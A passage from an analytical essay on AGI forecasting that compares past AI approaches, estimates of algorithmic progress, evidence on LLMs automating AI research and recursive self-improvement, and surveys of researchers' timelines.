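| Backpropagation | 1970; popular from 1986 | 2012 (AlexNet) | 42, or 26 from 1986 | Still trains nearly all neural networks |
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012 (AlexNet) | 23 | Became the standard for images; transformers later took over part of this work |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | Early 2020s | About 30 | Became part of many LLMs |
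| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | 1997 | 2016 (Google Translate) | 19 | Transformers replaced it for language |
| Deep reinforcement learning for games | 2013 | 2016 (AlphaGo), for games only | 3 | Did not lead to general agents; LLM training adopted some of its methods |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2020 (GPT-3), 2022 (ChatGPT) | 3 to 5 | Became the basis of nearly all LLMs |
| Deep learning from human preferences | 2017 | 2022 (ChatGPT) | 5 | Became a standard stage of LLM training |
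| Capsule networks | 2017 | None | – | Stalled |
| Modern state-space models | 2021 | From 2024, in some hybrids with attention | About 3 | Partly absorbed into LLMs |
| Written chain of thought | 2022 | 2024 (OpenAI's o1) | 2 | Became the basis of reasoning models |

Approaches from before 2000 took about 20 to 40 years to reach leading systems, while the successful ones since 2010 took two to five. More computation, more money and better software probably explain much of the change. But the comparison also makes recent approaches look faster than they are, because only the fast ones have had time to succeed. An idea from 2017 that takes 25 years cannot appear in the table as a success until 2042.

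Three of the ten approaches date from 2017, and they fared very differently. Hinton, already one of the most famous researchers in the field, proposed capsule networks that year. Ordinary image networks can detect an eye, a nose and a mouth without accurately representing how they fit together. A capsule is a group of units that represents a part of an object along with its position and orientation. The network recognises the whole object only when the capsules for its parts give matching predictions about it. The method did well on handwritten digits but was slow and did much worse on more complicated pictures. The transformer, proposed by less well-known researchers, began as a better way to translate languages.

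DeepMind also published AlphaZero in 2017. Someone who trusted the research pipeline that year might easily have bet on game-playing agents, which had more spectacular results than any language model. They would have picked the wrong route, although reinforcement learning later became an important part of LLM training.

Histories of AI mostly cover successes like the transformer, which biases our sense of the odds. If researchers publish 100 promising approaches in a year and one reaches leading systems within five years, someone who knows only about that one will think promising approaches succeed within five years, but an investor who picked one at random would have had a 1% chance of choosing it. This bias matters less for predicting whether research as a whole will produce a successor, because that requires only one success. To estimate how often such successes happen, we should count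 the years without a breakthrough, including most of the four decades before AlexNet.

State-space models are a more recent test. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model updates a fixed-size summary with each token, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement* said that several such designs, including Mamba, had matched transformers without substantially beating them. The commenter inferred that all these designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale.

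Another commenter replied that the bottleneck might be the overall approach. All these models learn mainly by predicting text, so a design that learned differently might not share their limit. Either way, replacing one component of an LLM doesn't seem to give a large advantage, and the pipeline may need to produce something less like an LLM.

### A few large advances or many small ones

If AI improves through many small discoveries, the pipeline can be fairly reliable, because no single discovery matters much. It is less predictable if most progress comes from rare, large ones. Researchers usually study this by estimating how much computation each discovery saves. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation is called a tenfold gain.

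In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared 103 transformers with 127 other language models and estimated that methods had become about 20,000 times as efficient in nine years. They credited the transformer with a sevenfold gain. Because gains multiply, its share of the total is log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20%. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate, which suggests the transformer was an important step among many.

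Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a different answer by running experiments. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 10, and adding published estimates for the others brought the total to a factor of less than 100.

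They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the previous leading design, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the computation typical of notable models in 2023 and got a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers. A better rule for dividing computation between weights and data gave another 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they counted gave 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,400-fold, and the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of it on the same logarithmic scale.

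That result depends on extending a trend from models with at most 29 million weights to models trained with far more computation. The transformer's share stays large under the other assumptions tested, but the exact gain could change a lot. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The total is still about 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000 it was meant to explain, perhaps because the study included no experiments on better training data.

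If they are roughly right, training methods go through long periods of small improvements, separated by rare large ones. This supports Alexander's decision to treat another advance as large as the transformer as a distinct event. It also means we have only one or two large improvements from which to estimate how often they happen, so no formula can give a precise answer.

This finding also makes a successor harder to recognise. An approach that would be hundreds of times better at full scale might look only a few times better in a university laboratory, or even worse than existing methods. A company in Alexander's scenario couldn't identify the best approach from small experiments, so it would have to test several proposals, each with a lot of computation. Large companies can afford such tests much more easily than anyone could in 2017, but testing could take longer than a few months.

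*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that scale matters most for the best-performing models it covers, where growth in scale accounts for more than all of the rise in benchmark scores. Better methods matter more for making small models as good as earlier large ones. But the paper compares existing language models with each other, so it offers little evidence about how much a different approach could add.

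### How much of the delay would remain

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander says developers spent most of this time scaling up, and wouldn't have to do it again because the data centres already exist. A laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain.

He is probably right about computation. The larger version of the original transformer took about 2 × 10^19 calculations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, more than 10,000 times as many. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated in 2025 that GPT-3's amount of computation cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. A small start-up could therefore train a new kind of model with as much computation as GPT-3.

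The commenter chose that number because it is also a rough estimate of what a human brain does in a lifetime. Bouchard cites a much higher figure of 10^18 calculations a second, about as many as one of the world's largest supercomputers. Over 30 years, that comes to about 3,000 times the commenter's estimate and would cost about $600 million at the same price. A leading company could pay for this, but most researchers with an unproven idea could not. At the other extreme, Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI. These estimates differ too much for us to know whether a small group could build an AGI without a large company's help.

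A new approach needs research on how to scale it, as well as computation. OpenAI published an influential rule for dividing computation between weights and data in 2020, but DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that it gave models too little data. So even with the right design, developers needed years to learn how to scale it well. Gundlach and colleagues say that finding the best way to scale a different design might take a similar effort.

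In a comment on Bouchard's post, Byrnes also wrote that, compared with 2018, researchers now have much more computation, better software for training large networks, and many more experts at dividing a training run among thousands of chips. The forum user titotal replied that much of this was designed for today's AI, and that a different paradigm would have its own bottlenecks. In 2020, for example, years of work on making Google searches fast would not have made LLMs fast.

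Byrnes answered that only some tools would transfer. Software that companies built for cloud computing in the early 2010s later helped people train neural networks, although nobody had designed it for that. Bouchard accepted this for general tools but was more doubtful about tools made specifically for deep learning.

How much of the existing work on LLMs can be reused depends on the successor. LeCun's V-JEPA 2 could use much of the same hardware and software, though it may be short of data on actions. Sutton's OaK design would fit existing systems less well, because every copy would keep changing its own weights. Companies now serve LLMs cheaply partly by having many users share one fixed set of weights. An approach without neural networks could reuse even less of the existing tools and expertise.

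In *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once a new paradigm does anything that looks impressive and close to AGI, reaching superintelligence (AI much better than people at nearly everything) will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* puts the same work at millions of person-years.

He reasons from the human brain. A fairly small genome specifies how it learns, and the same design lets people farm, do physics and run businesses. He infers that an AI with a similar learning method would figure out each field for itself, without engineers having to adapt it each time. But he concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, and his examples of exceptions include wheels on suitcases. A small genome also doesn't show that researchers can quickly find or copy what it specifies. Neuroscientists have studied the brain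 for more than a century without working out how it learns.

Alexander's five years is also the time until a popular product, not until AGI. The transformer is now nine years old, and LLMs are still not AGI on most definitions, as Bouchard says in reply to Byrnes. A new approach could move faster because it would start with today's computers and perhaps with help from LLMs, but it would still have to reach AGI, which the transformer has not yet done.

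The delay makes a large difference to a forecast. Suppose we use Alexander's formula with a = 9, ask for AGI within ten years, and give the next large advance an even chance of being enough. If scaling up takes one year, the advance must come within nine years, and the chance of AGI is half of 9/18, or 25%. If scaling up takes five years, the chance is half of 5/14, or 18%. If it takes nine, the chance is half of 1/10, or 5%. (These figures ignore the possibility that the approach already exists, and that a second advance succeeds where the first one failed.)

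### Why many programmes are not many independent chances

The number of research programmes is the strongest reason to trust that research will produce a successor to large language models. LeCun, Sutton, Silver and Sutskever are pursuing different ideas, as are many less famous groups, and it may seem unlikely that all of them will fail.

Suppose five programmes each have a 10% chance of producing AGI by some date. If the programmes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If they all succeed or fail together, that chance is only 10%.

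The truth is probably between these, because the programmes share some risks. Nearly all use deep learning and similar chips, and they depend on investors who might all leave after a crash in AI shares. AGI may also need an insight into learning or reasoning that nobody has yet, in which case all five would fail for the same reason.

To model a shared obstacle, suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI is within reach of current ideas. If it is, each of the five programmes has a 20% chance of success; otherwise none can succeed. Each programme still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^5), or 34%. If there is only a 20% chance that AGI is within reach, and each programme then has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%.

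Adding programmes then helps much less than it would if they were independent. With 20 independent programmes at 10% each, the chance of at least one success would be 88%. With the 50% obstacle it would be 49%, and no number of further programmes could raise it above 50%. A billion dollars for a new company therefore raises the chance of success more if the company tests a different assumption rather than the same one again.

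Real disagreements between researchers can raise the chance that one of their programmes succeeds. Bouchard observes that LeCun's and Sutton's plans seem incompatible, and that both could be wrong. But if exactly one of several theories must be right, the failure of one makes the others more likely to succeed. In the extreme case, where no two of the five programmes could both succeed, the chance that one of them does would be 50%, slightly more than if their outcomes were independent.

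All of this assumes that a single successful programme would be enough. AGI might need several components, such as continual learning from one group and a better world model from another. Suppose it needs three, and each has a 60% chance of being ready by 2035. If they are independent, the chance of having all three is only 22%, but if they depend on the same discovery, it could be as high as 60%. A shared obstacle therefore lowers the chance of success when any one programme would be enough, but raises it when AGI needs all of them.

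## Whether language models could find their own successor

All the programmes in the research pipeline still depend on people for their main ideas. If LLMs could do AI research themselves, they could speed up the search for a successor without ever becoming AGI. That could bring forward S, the year another approach reaches AGI.

Adam Marblestone made this argument to Transformer about continual learning. He said scaling doesn't have to solve the problem directly, since an LLM "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher". He doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks going outside the current paradigm will be too hard for LLMs.

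Other people expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. They and Marblestone could both be right, because automated research might only produce better LLMs. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, assumes that much of AI research is software engineering, such as making code more efficient and testing training methods. He leaves open whether automating that work would only speed up progress on the familiar kind of AI or would change the nature of AI. If LLMs can't reach AGI, only the second outcome could lead to it.

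### What LLMs can do in a research project

A research project involves choosing a question, forming an idea, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on all of these steps except choosing the question. They used two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question, six days, $3,000 worth of model use and time on specialised chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

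They rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. But the agents had done all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding program, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

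The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and the reviewers said they resembled their own early approaches. This fits a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in which specialists rated an LLM's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In a follow-up, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, and once the results were in, ratings fell further for the LLM's ideas than for the human ones.

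The agents were much worse at deciding what an experiment had shown. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then argued that no approach of that kind could work. Both started with their most ambitious hypothesis and gave it up early, so they ended with weaker ones. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

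Each agent could ask a separate copy of the model to review its draft, and in about 15 rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again. If LLMs can judge research better than they can do it, developers could use those judgments as a reward in reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

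Giving up early is a particularly serious fault in a search for a successor, because the right approach, like the transformer, might show its full advantage only at large scale. An agent that drops ideas after a few hours of small experiments would probably reject it.

We know least about how well language models can choose research questions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is progress, but choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a problem that deserves five years of work.

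Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. The original authors had also spent months on their questions. The team discloses that some core members were already known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is close. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so the result doesn't depend on one model or one surrounding program. However, stronger models have come out since, and higher reasoning effort had already improved the agents' work between the pilot runs and the main ones.

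### Algorithms that computers have discovered

Computers have already discovered some useful algorithms in searches that people set up. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, published in 2025, has an LLM propose changes to a program, runs each new version and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. It also made an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. AlphaEvolve could write an almost unlimited number of programs, but people chose the problem, supplied a starting program and wrote the test that scored each version.

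The learning rule that Silver, Oh and their colleagues reported in 2025 is closer to what a successor would need. The rule was a neural network that took in an agent's actions, predictions and rewards and set targets for the agent's next update. The search could produce an enormous range of rules by adjusting that network's weights. But the researchers decided what information the rule received and what it could change, and they scored it on video games. The search used numerical optimisation without an LLM, so it is evidence that computers can discover learning rules, but not that LLMs can.

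Two older Google projects show why it matters who defines the search. In 2019, researchers searched a space of about 10^115 possible network designs built from standard components, starting from the transformer. The best design matched the large original transformer at translation with 38% fewer weights, but it never replaced the transformer in leading LLMs. In 2020, AutoML-Zero made far fewer assumptions and assembled whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Even for trivial tasks, good algorithms could be as rare as one in 10^12. The project rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, an idea already decades old.

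An LLM can make a wide search more practical because it can guess which changes are sensible instead of making changes at random. But it learned what is sensible from existing research, so it might avoid the unfamiliar designs that a successor would require.

The search also needs a way to score each attempt. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics LLMs now excel at, where persistence uncovers many easy improvements that people have missed. This is plausible when a short training run can provide the score. Kirgis and colleagues list several such successes, including agents that beat a human baseline at making a small language model train faster.

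Researchers could try to design a similar score for continual learning. They might have a system learn 100 unfamiliar subjects in a row, then measure how quickly it learns the last one and how much it remembers of the first. LLM agents could then test thousands of designs against that score. Some of the best-scoring designs would do well only because of peculiarities of the test, and a design that worked at small scale might not work at large scale. Still, this would be easier for an LLM than inventing a new theory of learning without a score to guide it.

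### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic rates how much Claude contributes to its AI research and development. In September 2026 it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. The ratings are not independent, because Anthropic used its own models to make them. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Anthropic's chart shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks, but completing none autonomously.

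OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

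Using OpenAI's data, Naam estimates that the company's models completed research tasks without human help 80% of the time only when the tasks were about 15 minutes long. The figure for July alone was about the same as for the first seven months of the year. By contrast, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours in METR's benchmark. Naam acknowledges that the tasks are different. A model that needs one hint from a person has still done most of the work, but it can't run a research programme by itself if it needs a hint every few hours.

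None of these measures shows whether research as a whole has sped up. In September Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of development. METR examined the company's internal data from mid-August to late October. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

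METR's figure is newer and includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, so it deserves more weight than Anthropic's earlier statement. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the change, but calls that number very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives further reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

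The kind of work AI contributed matters more to the search for a successor than the exact speed. Anthropic's researchers mostly use Claude as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). There is therefore good evidence that LLMs help people improve LLMs, but it does not show that LLMs can find a different kind of system.

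### Why faster coding doesn't speed up discovery as much

As with software releases, the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Six weeks go on work that AI makes ten times faster, such as coding, and four on work that it doesn't change. The six weeks shrink to 0.6, so the project now takes 4.6 weeks and is about 2.2 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the whole becomes

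1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. To make the project five times faster, AI would have to speed up about 89% of the work tenfold.

This may explain why employees' estimates are so much higher than METR's. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A twelvefold gain on 55% of the work would double the overall pace. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not mean an equal gain for the whole company.

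AlphaEvolve made one of the calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster, but DeepMind reported that total training time fell by only 1%.

Experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to the final training runs of its models and the rest to experiments. If agents write ten times as much code but the company has the same number of chips, most of the new experiments will have to wait. The wait would be longer for a successor that shows its advantage only at large scale, because each fair test would need many chips.

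The formula can also underestimate the gain, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. When code takes less time to write, they can try ideas that once took too long to program, and a careful agent might choose experiments that need less computation. A small group with an unusual theory of learning could benefit more than a large company, since it may have plenty of ideas and few engineers.

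Suppose a successor would take ten years without help from LLMs, with four years spent waiting for an insight and six spent developing it. If LLMs only make the development three times faster, the total falls to six years. If they also halve the wait for the insight, it falls to four.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Better AI could speed up research, which would produce still better AI. People call this recursive self-improvement, although they use the term for anything from a helpful coding assistant to a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues ask, more precisely, whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computation stopped growing.

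Whether language models could find their own successor depends on whether AI improves faster than research gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train an equally capable model. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. This implies that after a 10% gain in efficiency, developers need about 10% more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. If the better AI supplies at least that much extra effort, the cycle of AI improving AI sustains itself.

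At present, better models seem to supply about half of the 10% increase in research effort that is needed. A 10% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 0.6 points. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly that period, Anthropic engineers estimate that the benefit of using Claude went from little or nothing to a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. So 0.6 points add about 5.5% to research effort, and people and chips have to provide the rest. For better models to supply the full 10%, each point would have to add about 15%.

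The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Using those numbers instead gives 2% to 4% per point, so the feedback would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam similarly estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, and he thinks a runaway process would require a major conceptual breakthrough. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies.

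The newest polls suggest the opposite. Anthropic's staff reported a gain from the latest internal model that was twice what they had reported from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, this doubling would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model was less than about five points better. The polls are too weak to support that conclusion, but they show how quickly the estimate could change. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising.

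One of Naam's supporting arguments in September was that progress had not yet accelerated, and METR's report makes that claim harder to defend. But a faster pace doesn't prove that the feedback sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that rapid progress can happen without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. In the same model, self-amplification can later end if research becomes difficult enough.

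Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Their argument assumes more automation than any laboratory has reported, so it is consistent with the feedback being weak today. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

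Even self-sustaining feedback might not lead to a successor. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become extremely good at raising benchmark scores but remain poor at making the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. LLMs would then improve quickly but keep the weaknesses that sceptics complain about.

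Cunningham and colleagues add that narrow progress might lead to broader progress. While trying to improve a benchmark score, an AI system might find a method that learns from few examples and updates its weights during use. People or the AI would still have to recognise what it had found. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, agents had good ideas but abandoned them too soon. If an agent kept working on an unfamiliar learning method through poor early results until the method beat the standard one at large scale, that would be strong evidence against Marblestone's doubt.

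## What researchers and forecasters expect

The technical evidence doesn't settle when AGI might arrive, so many people rely on what experts expect. Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body for AI researchers. In results released in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

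### What the AAAI survey measured

The AAAI (2025) survey received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports the result as 76% of all 475, but respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% is a percentage of between 150 and 260 people. AAAI warns that respondents to the physical AI questions selected themselves, and the same caution applies to the AGI questions.

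Many respondents already doubted that neural networks were enough, and about 62% thought at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. They may be right, but people who train LLMs for a living would probably have answered differently.

The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models, but the survey question was about scaling up current AI approaches in general. Respondents could answer "very unlikely" whether they expected LLMs with better memory and more reinforcement learning to reach AGI by 2029 or thought AGI was a century away. The result is therefore evidence only against reaching AGI through scaling alone, and doesn't show when respondents expect AGI.

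The AAAI survey is also old, because AAAI carried out the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents a follow-up, but it is a video discussion about AGI, not another survey.

The closest thing to a repeat is an online poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough. Cybernews asked about current methods in general, not just scaling, so the drop from 76% to 52% doesn't show that researchers changed their minds. The sample is small, and respondents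 could qualify by contributing to a single preprint.

Cybernews also asked when researchers expected AGI, which AAAI did not. Of the 103 researchers, 23 said AGI already exists, 25 expected it within two years, and 20 expected it in three to five years. That is 68 people, and 54 of the 103 said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 must have given one of those three dates and also said a breakthrough is needed. Unless some of them contradicted themselves by saying that AGI exists and still needs a breakthrough, these 19 expect both the breakthrough and AGI within five years.

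### Surveys that ask for dates

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The corresponding year was 2047 in the 2023 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2061 in 2016. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that its questions were nearly identical to those of earlier rounds, so new wording probably doesn't explain the large shift between 2022 and 2023.

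Respondents in the latest round also forecast when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined forecast was 2098. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes both questions as being about feasibility. The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of tests and puzzles when asked about "every task", but of nurses and diplomats when asked about "every occupation".

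Forecasts also depend on the format of the question. AI Impacts gives half the respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asks how many years it will take to reach it. It gives the other half a number of years and asks for the probability. In 2022, the combined forecast was 29 years among respondents asked for years and 46 years among those asked for probabilities, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. The reanalysis of the survey forecasts therefore recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. Its own summary, which combines tasks and occupations from an earlier round, gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

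The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The round used the definition of AGI based on the 90th-percentile professional, with two extra conditions. The system must outperform that professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

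The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

The panelists were also predicting each other's opinions. FRI asked when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks agreement will take another five years should answer 2045. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises how FRI worded and reported an earlier question about panelists' judgements. A reply points out that researchers sometimes ask people to predict others' answers because it encourages honesty.

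FRI's experts expect large effects sooner than they expect AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median, but the difference is consistent with the view that AI could transform society without passing a strict test of AGI.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

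AI researchers have often expected too much too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can. AAAI says overpromising led to several "winters", periods when interest in AI collapsed.

Several recent forecasts were too cautious. In spring 2026, FRI's experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon in METR's tests would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Eight hours is less than 1.4 doublings beyond Mythos Preview, which would take about ten months even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

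The panel was also too cautious about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026. One early success doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but if success had been equally likely in each year, 60% by 2040 would have meant only about a 6% chance per year.

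The experts' errors were about software and mathematics, where LLMs have improved fastest, so they don't justify shifting every AGI forecast by the same amount. The AI Impacts surveys give a more general reason to suspect that researchers have been too slow to update their forecasts. A forecaster who has already taken the evidence into account should be about as likely to move the expected date later as earlier, yet all three revisions since 2016 moved it earlier. Three revisions are only weak evidence, especially since different people answered each time.

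Another survey, from 2012 and 2013, makes the trend look less clear. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report that its median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050. The latest AI Impacts date falls within that range, although deep learning had barely begun to attract attention in 2012. Müller and Bostrom used a looser definition, covering most professions rather than every task, so their respondents might have given a later date for the AI Impacts question.

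### Forecasts that allow for missing ideas

These surveys didn't include a question about how long any missing ideas will take to find, but some well-known researchers have addressed this more directly. Hassabis's estimate of a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing doesn't include a date for AGI. But at a Google event in May 2025 he predicted AGI just after 2030, so he evidently didn't expect any missing ideas to take decades to find.

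Sutskever is more certain that something is missing, and his estimate was 5 to 20 years from November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who led AI work at Tesla, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI agents still lacked continual learning and were not good enough at using computers or handling images and sound, problems he considered difficult but solvable. He was replying to people who expected agents to do most office work within a year or so, and he did not argue that LLMs were a dead end.

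All three think something important is or may be missing, yet their dates are mostly earlier than the median date from FRI's experts. The definitions differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable. Sutskever's target, for example, was human-level learning, which is not in FRI's definition.

Sutskever's later post on X clarified what he expects from scaling, but didn't change his dates. He and Karpathy made their forecasts before ARC-AGI-3 came out and before the main mathematical results of 2026. Either could reasonably give an earlier or later date now, depending on whether he thinks those results show progress on the abilities he considered missing.

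### What prediction markets can tell us

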